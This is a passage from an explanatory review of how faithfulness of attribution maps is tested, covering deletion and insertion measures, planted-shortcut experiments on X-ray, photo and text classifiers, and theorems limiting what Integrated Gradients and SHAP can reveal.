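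Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0 with a fixed filler and about 0.6 with the new one. With the new filler, retraining made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1 per cent of the time ROAR takes.

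Some inconsistencies remained, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps. ROAD's bias probably arises because it fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, which works well for a single pixel but not for the middle of a large gap. Following a blurry map removes whole blocks, which destroys more of the picture than following a speckled map that highlights the same region. Grad-CAM maps are always blurry, so they may score better for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

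### One group at a time

An ordinary deletion test removes the lowest-ranked pixels last, when the model's confidence may be unable to fall any further. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a bird for which removing the top 30 per cent of pixels cut the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by either of two attribution methods or at random. The later removals therefore could not distinguish the three rankings.

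An alternative, SaCo, divides the pixels into groups by attribution and removes one group at a time from the intact image. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference between their attributions to the score if removing the group with the higher attribution has the larger effect, and subtracts it otherwise. It then divides the result by the total size of the differences, so the final score runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about 0.

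For example, suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the largest effect, as expected, which adds the differences between its attribution and the other two, 3 and 5. The other two groups are in the wrong order, which subtracts the difference between their attributions, 2. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

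SaCo keeps most of the image intact, but it still fills the gaps with the image's average colour. Its results also depend on the number of groups. With 5 groups, a method called Transformer Attribution scored 0.57 and another called ATTCAT scored 0.32. With 20 groups, ATTCAT scored higher, with 0.36 against 0.29 for Transformer Attribution.

### Adversarial replacement

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) avoid blank patches by replacing pixels with slightly different values chosen to increase the model's error. To make an adversarial copy of the whole image, they add a little random noise, then repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that increases the error, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They then copy only the selected pixels from this version into the original. If the map is faithful, replacing the highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy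 more than replacing the lowest-ranked ones.

A random map can be used to test the replacement procedure itself. Its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are equally arbitrary, so the accuracy curves should coincide whichever are replaced first. Any consistent gap between the curves comes from the replacement procedure. In tests on images, sound recordings and brain signals, the gap was generally closer to zero with adversarial values than with zeros or values interpolated from neighbours.

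Testing with small adversarial changes can mislead when a feature is saturated, like the token in the earlier worked example. A small change to the token leaves the score the same, while a small change to the lung lowers it. The test would therefore favour a gradient map that highlights only the lung, although the model relies mostly on the token.

### How far the tests disagree

Which attribution method looks best often depends on the test. Hsieh and colleagues compared methods on six kinds of input, using three tests of faithfulness that replaced parts of the input with adversarial values, interpolated values or zeros. For all six, the method that scored highest on the adversarial test was different from the top method on either of the other tests. For images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM scored highest on the adversarial test, while Grad-CAM itself scored highest on the other two.

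Wu and colleagues found that SaCo's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four older measures, which had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. The low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. Integrated Gradients ranked first of ten methods on the three older measures that remove the most important pixels first, and last on the one that removes the least important first. Random maps also did better than some recent methods on the older measures. If random maps outscore a method on a measure, that measure can't support a claim that the method is faithful.

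Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect filler. Suppose an X-ray shows clouding in the lung and has the same hospital token in two corners. The model adds 0.9 to the score if at least one token is present, and 0.1 if there is clouding. Removing either token alone doesn't change the score, because the other is still there, but removing the clouding lowers it by 0.1.

| Map's ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
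|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens equal, then clouding | 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.53 | −1 |
| Clouding, then tokens equal | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.77 | 1 |

The map with the better deletion area gets the worst possible SaCo score. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because deletion measures the effect of removing parts together, while SaCo measures the effect of removing each part alone.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that one map could be optimal on ten measures of faithfulness at once, provided its attributions best match the effects of removal for every collection of sets of parts. No map meets this condition for the X-ray with two tokens. Removing the clouding matters more than removing one token, so the clouding must have a higher attribution than either token. But removing both tokens matters more than removing one token and the clouding, so a token must have a higher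 attribution than the clouding.

Researchers can at least check whether a measure gives stable results. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a method from psychological testing and treat every image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. They measure the judges' agreement with

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

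If α is near 0, the ranking on one image barely helps predict the ranking on the next. But a high α doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because a measure that always put the blurriest map first would be perfectly consistent. Hsieh and colleagues' adversarial test gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 comparisons, but in only 5 of the 9 that used images. In discussing these results, they warn that interpolation can produce consistent rankings simply because it leaves some information in place.

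### Why this class and not that one?

Even a sound test can fail to fit the user's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". Deletion and insertion track the probability of one class, so they test only answers to questions like "Why husky?".

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "husky" and 0.3 for "malamute", a similar breed. Blanking out the head lowers these to 0.1 and 0.05. Under the deletion test, this drop counts as a success for a map that highlights the head. But the model still gives "husky" twice the probability of "malamute", so the result does not show that anything in the head made it prefer "husky".

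Elisha and colleagues propose measures that track the difference between the probabilities of two classes. For a picture of a sports car, they compute a map of the evidence for "convertible" over "sports car" and remove the pixels it highlights. If the map is right, the probability of "sports car" should then be much higher than that of "convertible". They usually replace the removed pixels with black, so the problem of unfamiliar images remains, although they report similar trends with blur and noise.

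This distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as pneumonia and healthy, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and either one determines their difference. The distinction matters most for classifiers with many similar classes.

### A correct map of a shortcut

Deletion tests compare the map with the model, and whether the model's evidence is proper does not enter the calculation. A classifier that relies entirely on a hospital's token can therefore do very well. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 when the token is visible and 0.05 when it is not, and the map correctly ranks the quarter with the token first. The probability falls from 0.9 to 0.05 at the first step and stays there. The area is

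(0.9/2 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05/2) / 4 = 0.16.

Deleting pixels in random order would give an area of about 0.48 on average. Suppose the area of 0.32 in the first example came from a classifier that uses signs of disease spread across both lungs. The classifier with the shortcut would then have the better result, because shortcuts such as tokens and tags are often small, and evidence in one small place disappears all at once. A developer who preferred the model with the lower deletion area could therefore choose the one with the shortcut.

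### Two classifiers from 2026

Two recent papers with overlapping authors used these tests on Grad-CAM, both with 200 images. One is the tree-bark study. In the other, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs from photographs.

| Test | Sign language: Grad-CAM | Sign language: random order | Tree bark: Grad-CAM | Tree bark: random order |
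|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.298 | 0.342 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.605 | 0.476 | 0.354 |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region, the signing hand. The result partly supports this. On average, hiding that region lowered the probability much faster than hiding random pixels, so the network probably needs something in it.

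Removing the highlighted pixels doesn't show what the network uses within them. Every class is a hand sign, so hiding the hand should reduce the accuracy of almost any network that works. It would be more useful to know why the network chose one sign over a similar one, but some signs differ only in the bend of one finger, and the maps are too coarse to separate individual fingers. In the five errors that Ahmed and Syfullah examine, the maps for the right sign and the wrong sign both highlight the same hand. The network reached 96.37 per cent accuracy when the same people could appear in training and test images, but only 85.18 per cent in a separate test on six people whose images it had not trained on. Some of the difference may come from the network's use of features of particular people's hands, and a map that highlights the hand can't rule this out.

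In the random controls, the deletion and insertion areas should be about equal if both tests use the same filler, because reversing a random order gives another random order. They are about equal for tree bark, at 0.342 and 0.354, but for sign language they are 0.211 and 0.605, which suggests that the two tests replaced pixels differently. If so, using a different filler changed the area by 0.39, three times the difference between Grad-CAM and random order on the deletion test.

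The tree-bark result is much weaker. The deletion areas differ by 0.044, and Grad-CAM's area has a reported spread of ±0.154. If that spread is the standard deviation across the 200 images, the average difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the variation between images. Ali and colleagues call the separation modest and attribute it to bark's texture, which provides evidence all over the trunk. That is plausible, but a network that used the trunk and its surroundings together could produce the same small difference.

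Ali and colleagues claim that the network does not rely on the background, citing these results and the maps, which mostly highlight the trunk. Together, these give some reason to think that the trunk matters, but they do not rule out an effect of the background, because a pixel can rank low in the map and still affect the output. Placing the same trunk in front of backgrounds from different sites would directly test whether the background matters.

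## Can a map expose a shortcut nobody suspects?

Only someone who already suspects the background would think to test the same tree trunk against different backgrounds. A developer can't run such a test for every possible cue, and the most dangerous shortcuts are the ones nobody thinks of. An attribution map can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because it covers the whole image. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the photographer's tag this way. A few successes don't show how often maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut, or how often they point to one the model doesn't use, but experiments with planted shortcuts can measure both.

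### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues based their 2022 experiments on a scenario in which an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five stages of bone development, X-rays of knees sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a cue to the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", two vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

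A planted cue is only useful for testing maps if the model has learned to use it. The researchers checked this with a spurious score, which for a cue and its class *c* is

P(model predicts *c* once the cue is added | model predicted another class without it).

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag makes it switch 180 of them to "pre-puberty". Its spurious score is 180 out of 200, or 0.9. The researchers classed models that scored above 0.85 for a cue as shortcut models, and those that scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class as normal. Because the score measures how predictions change when a cue is added, the researchers knew which models used the tag without looking at a map.

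They then made maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared the maps in three situations using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests.

| Situation | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows the cue | Shortcut model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High similarity |
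| The user doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it | Shortcut model's map and normal model's map of the same image | Low similarity |
| False alarm | Normal model's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map for a shortcut model | Low similarity |

As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

### The tag lights up either way

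These are the average similarities to the ideal map for images with the tag:

| Attribution method | Hands: shortcut, normal | Knees: shortcut, normal | Dogs: shortcut, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

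On the hand X-rays, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 in models that used the tag and 0.56 in models that ignored it. Given the published standard errors, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores count as moderate similarity. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal models matched the ideal map better than those of the shortcut models. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both kinds of model, probably because its maps tend to reproduce whatever stands out in a picture. Clark and colleagues later found similar false alarms with watermarks.

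None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. In the main results, the average similarity between a shortcut model's map and the ideal one never exceeded 0.35 on any collection, and for the gradient on hands it was only 0.21. A table in the appendix gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same gradient comparison, so the size of this failure is less certain than the tag result. Even a high similarity score would not be enough in practice, because an engineer who saw the background correctly highlighted would still not know that the blur was the problem.

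The images without a cue are the hardest part of the study to interpret. For hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of the tag models and the normal models had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Whether this difference is a sign of a shortcut depends on how similar the maps of two normal models are to each other, which the paper does not report. If their similarity is also about 0.37, because training started from different random weights, the difference is no sign of a shortcut. If it is 0.9, the difference is a strong sign of one.

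The same paper tested two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, and the other ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Both could help with the visible cues, but only if the user already knew what to look for, because the user has to include the tag among the concepts or start the ranking from a tagged image. In the paper's user study, people who had not heard about the possible cues did not conclusively reject the shortcut models with any of the methods.

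### Making sure the model needs the cue

It may be too strict to define the ideal map as one that highlights only the tag. A spurious score of 0.9 shows that the tag can change most predictions, but the model may also use the bones, in which case a correct map should highlight both.

This problem was worse in earlier work. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then compared the maps with a mask of the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on these pictures and found that it could do well with the animal alone, the background alone or both. A map that highlighted the dog was therefore not necessarily wrong.

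They solve this by making the original content useless. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that depends on the new label. A model that ignores the cue can't expect an accuracy above the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are independent of the original content, so a model that is right 95 per cent of the time must be relying almost entirely on the cue.

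Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on photographs of similar bird species. The cue was a watermark, blur, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue in part of the picture. Seventy of the networks reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. Nearly all of their attribution should fall in the region where the cue can appear, but none of the five methods tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in a region that covered 40 per cent of the picture, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map.

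The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. If only one class has the watermark, a network can identify the other class by the missing watermark. A pneumonia classifier might likewise label a patient healthy because the X-ray has no hospital tag, and the map could highlight the lungs instead of the empty corner where the tag would be. This is a particular problem for an engineer who has only untagged images to inspect.

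Raising *r* makes the original bird useful again, so the correct share of attribution is no longer 100 per cent. The Shapley formula still gives a lower limit. Let *a* be the accuracy that the network can achieve from the bird alone, which is at most *r*. For a network that is always right when it sees the cue, the value of the cue is

½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *a*)] = ½ · (1.5 − *a*),

where 0.5 is the accuracy with neither cue nor bird. The value of the bird is ½ · (*a* − 0.5). The two values add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is 1.5 − *a*, which is at least 1.5 − *r*. With *r* = 0.8, the cue should receive at least 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, but not for the other cues, even though it is designed to approximate Shapley values.

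Developers most need help with less visible cues, and no method handled these reliably. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before analysing the real model, by training models that must use a known cue and checking that the method highlights it. This test can rule out a method that misses the known cue. But the result applies only to that cue, so a method that highlights a watermark may still miss a blur.

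### Planted words

Text offers an easier test, because a cue can be a single word and a method can rank all the words by importance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In the others, the word counted only when a second word was also present, or the label depended on the order of two words.

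The researchers confirmed that the models had learned these rules. On test examples where only the planted words determined the label, the models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original text were right half the time. The researchers scored each method by its precision, the share of planted words among the one or two words it ranked highest.

The results depended heavily on the model. For BERT, ranking words by the overall size of their gradients gave a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine datasets, and 0.87 on the worst. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, the same method had a precision of around 0.5 on six of the nine. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a precision of 1 for the LSTM when the shortcut was a single word, but only 0.35 on long reviews when the shortcut needed two words.

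Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, so each word also has a list of gradients. Averaging that list, instead of measuring its overall size, lowered precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative values cancel. The baseline made a similar difference for Integrated Gradients. With a single planted word in long film reviews, precision was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with the marker BERT uses for a hidden word, and 0.28 with the marker it uses for padding.

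Every result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. But the experiment shows that a map can rank a learned shortcut at the top almost every time, given the right method, model and settings. It also shows why a developer can't assume the default settings will do this. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts that a few highlighted words can show, and they doubt that a reader could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

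### Can a program see what people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, trained to tell from an explanation whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen. Guessing would score 0.5.

For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. They then trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The pictures were computer-drawn shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the cue was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. In the scores for Integrated Gradients below, "unrelated" images are those that had no cue and came from classes that the cue did not predict.

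| Planted cue | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unrelated images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the program could identify a shortcut model almost every time, even from an image unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

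They also criticise the similarity scores in the earlier study, which they tested on two invented explanation methods. The perfect method produces maps that highlight exactly what they should, and the useless one produces random noise. On the measure for unknown cues, the perfect method scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish them. This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had a similarity close to 0. The small constant C in the SSIM formula may explain the difference. If the values in two maps vary very little compared with C, the factor that compares their patterns is close to 1 whatever the maps look like. Changing the scale of the maps could therefore move the score from near 0 to near 1.

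### How the two results fit together

The 2022 papers can both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because a map can contain information that its viewer can't use. The engineer has only one model and doesn't know how its maps would look without the shortcut, whereas the program was trained on maps from 140 models, labeled by whether each model had the shortcut. The maps of shortcut and normal models had a similarity of 0.37, so they could still differ in ways that such a program can learn.

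Cardozo and colleagues also trained the program separately for the square, the stripe and the noise, on models they had deliberately taught to use that cue. Nobody could do this for a cue they didn't suspect. The cue was unknown only in that it could be missing from the image. A stronger experiment would train the program on models that rely on the square or the stripe, then test it on models that rely on the noise. If it still worked, it might also help with shortcuts nobody had planted.

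It is also unclear whether the program detected reliance on the cue or just exposure to it. The normal models trained on clean pictures, so they had neither used the cue nor seen it. In the cat and dog experiment, networks that had never seen a watermark produced different maps from networks that had seen uninformative watermarks. Adding normal models trained on pictures with an uninformative cue would show which of the two the program detects. The simple shapes are another reason for caution, since the near-perfect scores on 3dshapes did not carry over even to dSprites.

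### Newer attempts

Recent studies rely more on comparisons between models or across many inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and combines the rankings over a whole dataset. It compares the tested model's rankings with those of a balanced baseline model and a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. The aim is to find regions the tested model may be using as a shortcut for the attribute. The developer has to choose the attribute in advance, but doesn't need to know where in the image it appears.

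*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both an image and a text. It measures how much each contributes to a prediction and flags predictions whose balance is unusual for a reference population. Adding a line naming the site to the text raised the text's share from 41.2 to 72.9 per cent. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At the looser one, it flagged 81.0 per cent of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4 and 6.7 per cent on the two datasets. The method did much better than the tag maps, but it needs a reference population without the shortcut, because if every report in a hospital named the site, reliance on that line would look normal.

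Other experiments vary how often the cue appears. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a larger share of the highest attributions fell on a planted patch as more of the dog pictures in the training set included it. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains models by hiding concepts, planted coloured blocks in none, some or all of the training images. Its results followed the models' growing reliance on the blocks, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three versions of a rival concept method followed that reliance reliably on both datasets. These results are good evidence that some explanations respond to what a model has learned, but in both experiments the cue was visible and the researchers knew where it was.

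*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to the engineer's situation because nobody has to name a suspected cue first. It looks for kinds of sound that recur in the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five misleading correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. This is the most direct evidence against the pessimistic 2022 result, though with three clear successes out of four, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

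A search that started from a model's mistakes did find the blur that the attribution maps missed. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) planted the same tag, stripe and blur in hand X-rays, but in the class for mid-puberty. It grouped the test images by which training images had influenced their predictions. For all three cues, the group with the worst errors consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80 per cent of the training images that had most harmed the predictions for that group contained the cue. The search needs labelled test images on which the shortcut fails. If the test images all came from the same hospital and had the same tag, those errors would not appear.

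### What one map is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single map should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's tag on X-rays. She looks at a map of one tagged X-ray, and the tag is highlighted. If such maps highlight the tag in 90 per cent of the classifiers that use it and in 70 per cent of those that don't, she should raise her estimate to about 24 per cent.

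Out of 1,000 such classifiers, 200 use the tag, and the map highlights it for 180 of them. The other 800 don't use it, but the map highlights it for 560. The chance that her classifier uses the tag is therefore

180 / (180 + 560) = 24 per cent.

Even if a method highlights the tag in 90 per cent of shortcut models, she learns very little from seeing the tag highlighted, because of false alarms.

Now suppose that she has only an untagged X-ray. Its map looks normal in 90 per cent of the classifiers that use the tag and in 95 per cent of those that don't. A normal map lowers the chance to

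180 / (180 + 760) = 19 per cent.

An odd-looking map would raise the chance that the classifier uses a shortcut to 33 per cent, but only 60 of the 1,000 classifiers would produce one. More maps of the same kind may not help much. Ten normal maps would lower the chance to about 13 per cent if each were independent evidence. But they all come from one classifier and none of the images contains the tag, so if one map fails to show the shortcut, the others probably will too.

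A method with fewer false alarms would help her far more. If the looser threshold in *Which Modality Decides?* detected 81.0 per cent of the shortcuts in her setting and falsely flagged 6.7 per cent of the other cases, a flag would raise the chance of a shortcut from 20 to 75 per cent.

She could also paste the tag onto an untagged X-ray that the classifier calls healthy. Suppose this changes the diagnosis to pneumonia 85 per cent of the time in classifiers that use the tag and 10 per cent of the time in those that don't, the same figures as the cut-offs for the spurious score. One changed diagnosis then raises the chance that the classifier uses the tag from 20 to 68 per cent, and one unchanged diagnosis lowers it to 4 per cent. But she can try this only if she has thought of the tag, and a map that highlights it may give her the idea.

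## What can be proved about attributions?

A proof can cover every model of a given kind, whereas experiments with planted shortcuts cover only the cues, models and settings that researchers have tried. The best-known proof about attributions shows that, for Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee correct conclusions about how a neural network responds to changes in its input. The positive results apply only to simpler models or to one decision at a time.

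### Completeness and linearity

The negative result, by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the property already seen in Integrated Gradients, written here with an average because the baseline may contain several images:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

Linearity concerns models whose features don't interact, so the output is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Each function can be any curve, so the model itself need not be linear. A linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

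For models without interactions, the two properties fix every attribution. Linearity reduces the problem to functions of one feature, and completeness then leaves only the value already given for SHAP:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline.

With a single baseline image, the attribution depends only on the function's value at two points.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Take a model with one feature *t*, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

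| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2π |
| −sin(2πt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2π |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small increase in *t* raises the output of one function, lowers the output of another and has no effect on the third. All three have an attribution of 0, so a user can't tell from the attribution which of them the model computes.

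Functions that behave identically near the input can also have any attribution. Suppose the output is 0 whenever *t* is between 0.9 and 1.1. The attribution is 5 if the output rises to 0 in a straight line from −5 at the baseline, and −5 if it falls to 0 in a straight line from 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about tests. A user wants to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output changes". The user sees the attributions for one input and can apply any rule to them. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting the first description across all models that fit it. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first description across all models that fit the second. For any complete and linear method,

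specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The proof uses two models, one for each description, that have the same attributions. Any rule based on the attributions must therefore treat the two models alike. If it rejects the first description with probability 0.3, for example, its specificity is at most 0.7 and its sensitivity at most 0.3. Whatever the probability, the two sum to at most 1. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

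The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, over a range that need not be tiny, and the baseline includes values outside that range. A black baseline usually includes such values, and a baseline made of training images needs only one image outside the range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can do this, since they compute functions made of such pieces.

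A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. The gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, because that is what it measures.

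### How often do attributions mislead?

A rule could work for every network ever trained and still fail for one contrived pair of models, in which case its guaranteed performance would be no better than a coin toss. The theorem therefore does not establish how informative attributions are for real networks. In the experiments with planted words, Integrated Gradients with a suitable baseline almost always ranked a planted word first.

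Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for a simple family of functions, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. When n = 2, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if *a* is above 0.5. With a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if *a* is above about 2.8. For any *a* in between, the attribution is negative although increasing x would raise the output. This happens for about 31 per cent of the functions.

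The general statement is that the share is between a quarter and a half for any baseline whose average xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, but that condition is not enough. A single baseline of 0.9 satisfies it for n = 2, yet the signs disagree for fewer than 1 per cent of the functions, because the attribution measures the change from 0.9 to 1, which is close to what the slope measures. The result holds for baselines that average zero, as the one in the example does.

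The same paper also tests real networks on three collections of small images and five tables of data, including one on wines and one on credit applications. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and examined 20 test inputs. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

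SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the pictures. These results show that the failure also occurs outside contrived functions. The picture tests may reveal little about shortcuts, though, because they changed single pixels, while a hospital's token covers many. A method could rank individual pixels poorly but still give the token as a whole a high attribution.

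The tests also involved small changes to the input, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the input with a baseline that may be very different from it. For a larger change, such as removing a token from an X-ray, the same X-ray without the token would be a suitable baseline. But as with the watermarked photographs, comparing the model's outputs for the two images is enough to show the effect of removing the token.

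### Querying the model

For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest starting from the question and running the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that this works if the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose it can change by at most L units for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε. The user tries *n* random values and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm for a model that ignores the feature, and its probability of detecting sensitivity is

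1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the expression in the inner brackets is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the output changes by 0.01 at some point, it must differ from its original value everywhere within 0.01 of that point. This stretch is 0.02 wide, or 40 per cent of the range, unless the point is near one end. Each random value therefore has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the change, and five values together have a 92 per cent chance.

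The number of queries needed rises quickly when many features can change together. With ten pixels, the chance that one random query reveals the change can be as low as 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting sensitivity with more than 90 per cent probability would take roughly 20,000 queries. Searching a whole X-ray at random is therefore impractical. A developer who already suspects a token needs far fewer queries, because they can compare the same X-rays with and without it.

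### Features that help without predicting

A different problem arises even when the attributions describe the model correctly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a classifier that reads two channels of a brain recording. One channel contains the signal of interest *z* mixed with a disturbance *d*, such as a heartbeat. The other contains only the disturbance:

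x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d.

The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers *z* perfectly. It gives both channels equally strong weights, although x₂ on its own contains no information about *z*. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. The uninformative watermark may have played the same role for the networks that sorted cats from dogs.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, one channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class and the other had 0.04. The best linear combination reached a correlation of 0.92, and it gave the weakly correlated channel twice the weight of the other. The researchers worried that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the brain function in question and miss the tissue that matters.

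Attribution methods treat the suppressor differently. Suppose *z* and *d* are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The table shows the attributions to x₁ and x₂ for two inputs where *z* is 1.

| Method | d = −1, so the input is (0, −1) | d = 1, so the input is (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
| SHAP, gaps filled independently | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
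| SHAP, gaps filled conditionally | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Pattern | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

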